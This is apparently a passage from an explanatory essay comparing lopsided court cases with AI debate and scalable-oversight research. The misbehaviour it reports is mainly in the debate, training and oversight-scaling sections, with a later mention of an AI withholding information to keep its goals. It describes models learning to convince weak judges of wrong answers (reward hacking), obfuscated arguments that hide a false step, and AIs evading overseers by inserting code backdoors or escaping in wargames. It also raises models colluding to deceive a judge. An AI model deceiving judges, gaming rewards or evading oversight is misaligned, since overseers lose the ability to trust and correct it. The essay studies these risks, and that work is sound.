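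Iossa and Palumbo still think self-interested parties can be useful when the judge might be biased. A party who knows that the other side hides evidence has more reason to look for that evidence and appeal a bad ruling, which helps deter biased rulings. But this works only if the losing side can afford to appeal, and tenants often can't when they must first deposit all the disputed rent to stay in their homes.

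## Experiments with AI advocates and weaker judges

In the economists' models, a judge can sometimes reach the right result by listening to parties who know far more about the dispute. AI researchers hope to supervise very capable models in the same way. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Training rewards the model that convinces the judge. The researchers reasoned that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so models should learn to win by telling the truth.

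Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they already know. They can therefore measure accuracy directly, which studies of real courts rarely can.

### Who the judge hears from

In the basic version of debate, both debaters are copies of one model, like two equally good lawyers. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The closest courtroom equivalent is a debt case where the defendant never appears, though many judges in those cases ask no questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position.

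Debaters can also differ in ability, as when a landlord's lawyer faces a tenant without one. Results for equal debaters may not apply to unequal ones, because a weaker debater may miss a flaw in the other side's argument or explain it badly. AI judges in these experiments also tend to know less than either debater, whereas a housing judge at least knows the law better than most tenants.

### Stories the judge could not read

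In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The judges could not see the stories, but the debaters could quote from them, and software marked which quotes were genuine. In consultancy, where a single model argued for one answer, that answer was wrong half the time.

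| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Probably at least 89% |

The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive, mainly by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the version that another model rated best. Judges became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant did.

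Newer work also suggests that one-sided persuasion is risky. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded unsure people of false answers as easily as true ones. Being right also helped models less than it helped human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general.

The success of debate in the story experiment depended on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story that supports the wrong answer. When people decided wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes. A tenant with a valid defense can also lose by arguing it weakly.

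### How far behind the judge can be

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate did better on all nine, but this was a fairly easy test because the consultant again argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters had no information the judge lacked, judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone.

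A bigger gap in ability between judge and debaters did not have a consistent effect. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text questions where the judge could see the same material as the debaters, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged copies of itself. These models are long out of date, but a judge could still be too weak to follow a debate, or capable enough that it doesn't need one.

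The researchers also separately analyzed cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Consultants were right in 71 to 88 percent of these cases, but judges believed them about as readily when they were wrong as when they were right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at catching wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used newer models and five pairings of debater and judge. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, offered a solution to a coding or logic problem, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much debate improved the judge's score compared with hearing only the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

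| Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4, possibly chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, possibly chance |

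The third and fourth pairings have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but debate clearly helped only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often failed to check the critic's claims. In a sample of the judge's correct decisions, it had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, when it mostly summarized the critic instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible.

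Later rounds of argument added almost nothing in the pairings where debate helped, so a single critique could be enough when the aim is just to judge an answer.

People may be better judges of a debate than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group that heard from one consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

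This result is encouraging but not decisive. The percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so chance could explain the 9-point difference in their final accuracy. The debate group also started below 50 percent, and people who were guessing would tend to do better on a second guess. Combining several people's votes worked better. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

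When AI judges had no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. AI and human judges therefore aren't interchangeable in these experiments.

A very weak judge may also do better if the advisers stop competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the advisers work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points the judge can check.

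### Training a model against a weak judge

The experiments above used debate only to judge answers. Using it for training is harder, because the model can learn the judge's weaknesses. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge. When the model argued alone, it learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without a critic, and 77.3 percent when training used the true answers.

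The researchers then tried an even weaker judge. The model learned to fool it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Extra rounds may therefore help in training even if they add little when judging a finished answer.

Although one model played both roles, equal ability alone did not make the contest fair. The judge favored longer criticisms, and in early runs the critic exploited this by writing more and more, winning almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

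This work is still experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### A strong debater against a weak one

The accuracy figures for debate in the story experiment come from copies of the same model. To compare different models, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters and rated them with Elo, a system from chess. It predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

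Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If defending the correct answer adds the same number of points to every debater's rating, this rating system is equivalent to the contest model of litigation, with the weight of the merits, m, equal to 10^(points added ÷ 400).

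If m is 3, as in the earlier court example, being right is worth 191 rating points. The honest debater's chance of winning then falls from 75 percent against an equal opponent to 25 percent against one rated 382 points higher. The figures are invented, but they show why a good result for equal debaters is weak evidence of what would happen in a mismatch.

In the tournament, arguing for the correct answer gave stronger debaters a larger advantage than it gave weaker ones. This helps when both sides are strong. It is less reassuring when a weak model argues for the correct answer against a strong one, because the weak model gets only the smaller advantage.

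In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which also matched models of different strengths, every debater did better when defending the right answer, but on questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. Both studies used unequal matches mainly to produce ratings. They did not focus on how often a strong model defending a falsehood beats a weak model defending the truth, which is the closest equivalent to a landlord's lawyer arguing a bad case against an unrepresented tenant with a good one.

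Two equally capable models can also differ in persuasiveness. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that the judge tends to favor whoever speaks second when debaters take turns, and that models argue better for positions they already hold. A model with a false belief would therefore argue better for that belief than for the truth.

### Predicting success from the size of the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how well oversight would work as the capability gap grows, that is, the difference in skill, knowledge, speed and resources between two parties. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then gave each model two more ratings for each of four games, one as the overseer and one as the AI that tries to get past it.

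In their model, as a player becomes more capable, its skill at a game stays flat until it can understand the game, then rises in a straight line, and then levels off. For example, a toddler can't play chess at all, and two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw. The Elo formula converts the overseer's and the AI's ratings at the game into the overseer's chance of success. An overseer rated 400 points below the AI at the game itself would succeed about 9 percent of the time.

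Oversight could also proceed in steps, with a trusted model helping to make a slightly stronger one trustworthy, and so on, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides have equal general ability, the target AI is 400 points more capable, and both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability. A single step then succeeds 50 percent of the time. Two smaller steps each succeed 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With three steps, all succeed 56 percent of the time, so more steps are not always better. If the overseer starts with no advantage, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps only 6 percent.

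| Game | How the AI side wins | Effect of a more capable AI | Effect of a more capable overseer | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge picks the wrong answer | Little change | Better oversight | 51.7% |
| Mafia | One hidden player outlasts five villagers | Better evasion | Better oversight, by a larger amount | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer misses a hidden flaw in a program | More flaws that work, but no harder to detect | Little change | 10.0% |
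| Wargames | The AI escapes in a role-played crisis | Little change | Better oversight | 9.4% |

These estimates use the best number of steps for each game. Debate looks far safer than the other games, but a judge would succeed 50 percent of the time by tossing a coin. The gap in debate is also between the judge and the debaters. A more capable AI improves both debaters, so the result does not show what happens when only the dishonest one improves.

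The tested models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the trends continue beyond the range Engels and colleagues observed. The models were also only pretending to be deceptive, at the researchers' request. In the coding game, more capable models were better at producing flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect.

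### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate is attractive for complex problems because the judge may need to check only one small point. In a dispute over a large program, the critic might say that a function returns the wrong value. The programmer cites the documentation for a library the function uses, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version than the one installed. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

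Debate works only if the honest side can find the flaw in the other side's argument. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater divides the case for a false claim into many steps. At least one step must be wrong, but nobody can work out which. This problem came up naturally in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater says it is prime. A quick test can show that this is false without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but to identify the right range they would have to find a factor, and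 no efficient general method for doing so is known. If the rules require them to challenge a specific range, they will probably choose the wrong one and lose.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by changing what the critic has to do. The prover, Alice, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches a question a person can judge. Alice earns points for correctly identifying Bob's mistakes, with larger mistakes worth more.

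Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 parts. Exactly one part is wrong, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each part is 99 percent likely to be true. Whichever part Alice chooses is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing. Bob can therefore reject the argument without finding the flaw.

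The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all the smaller questions and her argument is stable. It also shows that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her expected reward low, using computation comparable to hers.

Stability means that small errors in the parts cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, and ρ must be small. Suppose two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so a 1 percent chance of error in each study produces at most a 4 percent chance of a wrong conclusion. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be true has a ρ of 10. The method rejects a true claim if Alice can find only unstable arguments for it, which makes the method safer but less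 useful.

"Comparable" computation can still be a lot. The limit on Bob's work includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each stage. This factor is 128 for two parts, about 164,000 for five and more than 10 billion for ten, so the method is practical only if each stage has few parts. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

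The proof assumes that the human judge answers the final question reliably, so it doesn't cover a debater who can manipulate that answer. An honest Alice can win even if Bob has unlimited computing power. But Bob's guaranteed strategy requires access to abilities like Alice's at every step, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest critic can beat a far more capable liar.

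## What unequal litigation implies about a far more capable AI opponent

Few AI experiments have focused on badly matched opponents, but courts deal with them every day. How far the evidence from courts applies to AI depends on what the AI would be doing and who would have to respond to it.

### Two contests with an AI on one side

Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model over a regulator's objections. The company's AI runs the safety tests, writes a 3,000-page argument that the model is safe, and drafts a reply to each of the regulator's questions within minutes. This AI may be the model whose release is in dispute, but the only legal parties are the company and the regulator. The regulator has to find any flaw in the argument, and if the dispute goes to court, a judge has to understand it.

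A bill that the AI company Anthropic drafted in 2026 suggests how such a contest might work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the US government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), so the government would have to persuade that judge in order to stop a release. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of it.

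In the second example, a debt buyer sues a nurse over a $1,900 credit card balance. An AI chooses whom to sue, drafts the complaint, responds to anything the nurse files and decides which settlement to accept. The debt buyer is still the plaintiff, and a lawyer may sign the papers, but perhaps no person at the company has read the file.

Parts of this already exist in England. The SRA, which regulates solicitors there, has authorized a purely AI-based law firm called Garfield that helps businesses recover unpaid debts. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes how a freelance consultant, Tamires Camal Taquidir, used Garfield to claim £7,000 in unpaid fees. The AI prepared everything from the first letter to the trial documents, including four witness statements. Taquidir was the legal party, and a human barrister argued the case and won.

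In that case, AI helped a freelancer sue one of her own clients, so the side using it isn't always the stronger one. But Garfield works only for people who sue and charges £2 a letter, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025). Garfield's founder says in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that law firms quickly saw how they could bring more small debt claims without hiring staff.

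### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about a far more capable AI opponent goes like this:

1. An adversarial safeguard works only if the opponent can contest the other side's claims.
2. Court outcomes shift when one side can't do this.
3. A far more capable AI would create a wider capability gap than the ones courts are used to.
4. Adversarial safeguards would therefore weaken against such an AI.

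Some writing on law and AI comes close to this argument without making it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals that designers give an AI to a contract, since neither can cover every situation in advance. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows other people, and perhaps a court, would hold her responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

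Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can rely on incomplete contracts because they expect a neutral process to fill the gaps. Their paper doesn't discuss what happens when one side argues much better than the other, so it neither makes nor denies the four-step argument. But if one side can usually persuade the court to fill the gaps in its favor, the other side has no reason to expect neutrality. The paper also leaves open whether AI will need special legal institutions.

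*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends using law to guide AI, partly because legal institutions encourage people to give explicit reasons. This benefit shrinks if nobody can test those reasons.

### How well each step holds up

The first premise is true almost by definition for default judgments. Most of the Connecticut debt suits that researchers checked ended in default despite missing documents. Still, the stronger side can have reason to be careful even when only some opponents are able to fight. A landlord who knows that one in five tenants will have a lawyer, but not which ones, has some reason to get every notice right.

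A party also has to use its abilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organization's capacity to oversee AI research from the oversight it achieves, since it may forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. A regulator whose excellent engineers never review the case file gets much the same result as a debtor who doesn't appear in court.

The evidence for the second premise is good but narrower than the argument needs. Offering tenants a lawyer prevented many judgments in Manhattan, and in Memphis while the rent money lasted, but made no detectable difference in the Massachusetts Housing Court. Outcomes can also change without a loss of accuracy, and a safeguard weakens only if it lets more errors through. Summers's study of New York repair claims is the best evidence that courts make such errors, though even most tenants with lawyers got no rent reduction.

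The third premise is uncertain because the weaker side may also have AI. So far, AI seems to have helped people start cases more than win them. By the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, self-represented plaintiffs filed 22.3 percent of federal civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, according to Cohen-Sasson.

In *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, Engstrom and Engstrom expect technology to widen the gap, because large repeat players have confidential data on past settlements that their opponents can't get. Car insurers use a program called Colossus to value injury claims, and reportedly settle them for about 20 percent less than before they adopted it, though other changes could explain part of the drop. Large companies also use software to predict results, which helps them choose which cases to settle, as Galanter's repeat players do.

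Extra ability can add only so much. In Engels and colleagues' model of oversight, skill at a task eventually levels off. Taquidir's case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, and no AI can recover an unrecorded conversation. In debt court, a mediocre lawyer already beats a defendant who never appears, so a brilliant AI could hardly do better in any one case.

A far more capable AI opponent could bring many more cases. A company won't sue over a $100 debt if preparing the lawsuit costs $150, but it might if AI cuts that cost to $5.

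The conclusion therefore depends on two further assumptions, that a wider gap keeps making a difference even when the weaker side is already competent, and that nothing else, such as an active judge, can make up for the weaker side's disadvantage.

### Gaps above basic competence

Most of the legal-aid trials compared full representation with little or no help. Getting an ordinary lawyer could matter a lot to someone who had none, even if replacing that lawyer with a superb one made no difference. A regulator with its own lawyers and engineers starts with far more expertise than most tenants, so the trials may be weak evidence about the first example.

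Some evidence suggests that differences between qualified lawyers affect outcomes. Philadelphia randomly assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer, and the court appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that, compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19 percent and the probability of a life sentence by 62 percent. The public defenders may have had more time or support rather than more skill, but a capable AI would give a company those advantages too.

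Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) directly tested gaps in capability between AI models. AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, without consulting them during the bargaining. The researchers ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

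The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences are fairly large. In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so people probably couldn't make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

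People did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. This matters because an adversarial safeguard depends on the losing side noticing that something is wrong. But these were colleagues trading household items, with no judge and little at stake, so the size of the effect may be very different in a lawsuit.

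Evidence from ordinary civil cases is less alarming. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used 102,721 American cases to forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. More detail about the facts, judges and lawyers improved the forecasts for predictable cases but added little for unpredictable ones, where we might expect a better lawyer to matter most. This is only weak evidence against an effect of lawyer quality, because the forecasts also used the filings, which already reflect the lawyers' work, and because the effects of well-matched firms may cancel out.

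Together, these studies make it likely that differences in advocates' ability can affect outcomes even when both sides have basic competence. None of them involved an advocate far beyond human ability, so they can't show how much larger the effect of a much wider gap would be.

### Absence and overload

Many people lose in court because they never appear or can't get through a simple procedure. In the Philadelphia divorce trial, for example, the main obstacle was the court's own paperwork. Institutions can fix problems like these without making the two sides equally skilled. Unlike many defendants in debt court, a regulator would show up, so debt court is a poor guide to the first example.

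But a regulator can show up and still leave most of a case unexamined. Suppose the company's safety argument contains 2,000 claims, three of them false, and the regulator has time to check 200 at random. The chance of checking at least one false claim is about 27 percent. If the AI writes 20,000 claims instead, three of them still false, the chance falls to about 3 percent. This can happen even if nobody at the company means to deceive the regulator.

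Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a choice, from real authority, the capacity to make that choice happen. A regulator who can block a release but can't understand the evidence has only formal authority. In practice, the company and its AI would make the decision.

### A judge who can't follow the argument

Active decision-makers seem to have narrowed the gap in some places, such as the Boston unemployment hearings. But those judges knew the law at least as well as the advocates in front of them. A housing judge who sees a three-day notice where the law requires five days doesn't need the tenant to point out the problem.

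A far more capable AI could outmatch the judge as well as the opponent. In a dispute over whether a model could hide a dangerous ability during testing, the judge may not know what to ask, and the AI may give an answer that is accurate but beside the point. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, AI judges who heard from only one model accepted its honest mistakes about as readily as its correct answers. The ability to outmatch the judge is the most important difference between such an AI and a stronger litigant, because the court evidence almost always involves a judge who could have spotted the error.

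Judges can use AI too, and *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of federal judges have done so at least once. In Los Angeles, judges are testing an AI clerk called Learned Hand. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) warns that people won't know whether the tool is being used in their case, which would make its mistakes hard to challenge. Judges who can't check the company's AI may not be able to check the court's AI either.

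### Duties, sanctions and retraining

Lawyers have duties to the court as well as to their clients, and breaking those duties can end their careers. Slaughter and May report that in 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to its regulator after misleading the High Court with search results from an AI system. Professional sanctions affect an AI only through the people who use it. They also work much better against mistakes that are easy to prove, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, than against subtly wrong arguments.

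Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think external penalties, such as fines or lost work, would be difficult to apply to AI. But people also avoid wrongdoing because they would feel guilty, so the two researchers suggest building AI that predicts when a community would judge an action wrong and counts that judgment against the action. This was a proposal for research rather than a working method.

In other ways, AI should be easier to control than a lawyer. Researchers can run a model through the same hearing 500 times to see when it misleads the judge, which nobody can do with a lawyer. They can also study the model's internal workings and retrain it. One system may also handle thousands of cases, so a single audit could find a fault that affects all of them.

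The company controls the AI, so the regulator and the nurse can't retrain it, and can inspect it only if the company agrees or the law requires it. Retraining also depends on someone recognizing bad behavior. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a model rewarded for convincing a weaker judge, with no critic present, learned to win with wrong answers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider an AI that withholds information to stop people from changing its goals. They describe this part as speculative, but if an AI did this, people would lose much of the benefit of being able to retrain it.

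### Never treating silence as agreement

A default judgment treats silence as agreement, and the debt cases are good evidence that this is often a mistake. A rule that lets a company release a model unless the regulator objects within 30 days would treat the regulator's silence the same way. A company with a fast AI could submit a new version every week until the regulator fell behind. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, Engstrom and Gelbach (2021) expect legal technology to unsettle several basic procedural rules written for an earlier era, and deadlines like this one could easily be among them.

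Requiring an explicit decision every time would prevent this tactic, but it would also delay safe models and valid claims. The rule would do little if the decision-maker approved files without reading them, as Connecticut's courts appear to have done.

### Making the stronger side prove its case

Economic theory supports putting the burden of proof on the better-informed side. Anthropic's draft bill would do the opposite by making the government prove the danger. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes a similar problem for people who believe a company's model discriminates against them. They may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, even though they lack access to the model and the money to train another, so some would probably give up.

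Moving the burden of proof to the company helps only if the judge can tell when the company has failed to meet it. Suppose a regulator reviews 200 models, half of them safe, and approves any model with a convincing safety argument. AI produces such an argument for 95 of the safe models and 80 of the unsafe ones, so the regulator approves 175 models, of which 80 are unsafe. If the regulator keeps the burden on the companies but requires evidence that they can produce for the same 95 safe models and only 10 of the unsafe ones, it approves 105 models, of which 10 are unsafe.

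### Evidence that the weaker side can check

Checkable evidence has some of the best support from AI experiments. Debate worked well on the science-fiction stories because software verified the debaters' quotes. A city inspection report plays a similar role in housing court, because a landlord's lawyer can't argue away a recorded lack of heat. But judges still have to act on the report, and New York's judges often did not.

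*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes a way for a claimant to produce evidence with fewer resources. The claimant uses a scaling law, a pattern in how results change as models grow, to estimate the best trade-off between performance and fairness that a large model could achieve. The claimant doesn't need to train a large model or see the company's. This method would help the regulator less if nobody yet knew how to measure the danger.

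### More active decision-makers

The evidence that active judges help the weaker side is mixed. Tenants in Chicago raised far more defenses when judges asked about them, but Engstrom and Engstrom cite hints that some kinds of hands-on judging, such as setting time limits and splitting a trial into stages, favor defendants, who are often the larger party in injury cases.

Judges are also short of time. Speakers at a Stanford conference that Saxena attended described judges handling more than 100 cases on some mornings. Engstrom and Engstrom still expect judges to be the main check on legal technology, largely because they consider the alternatives, including shared data and publicly funded tools, unrealistic. This supports giving judges more time and technical help, but it does not show that judges could keep up with a far more capable AI.

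### Expert help for the weaker side

Courts have tested expert help in several randomized trials, and it often worked. A lawyer or a good adviser could be enough for the nurse, because many debt claims have flaws that an ordinary professional can spot. The regulator, facing a technical argument from a far more capable AI, would probably need an AI of its own. But Elasky and colleagues found that an AI critic helped only when it recognized wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims.

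Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the AI it oversees does. For example, a regulator might have its AI repeat the company's tests instead of debating what the results mean.

The most capable critic may be a copy of the company's own model. Using one would close the gap in ability, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge. The regulator might reasonably prefer a somewhat weaker model from another developer, if it can still find the flaws.
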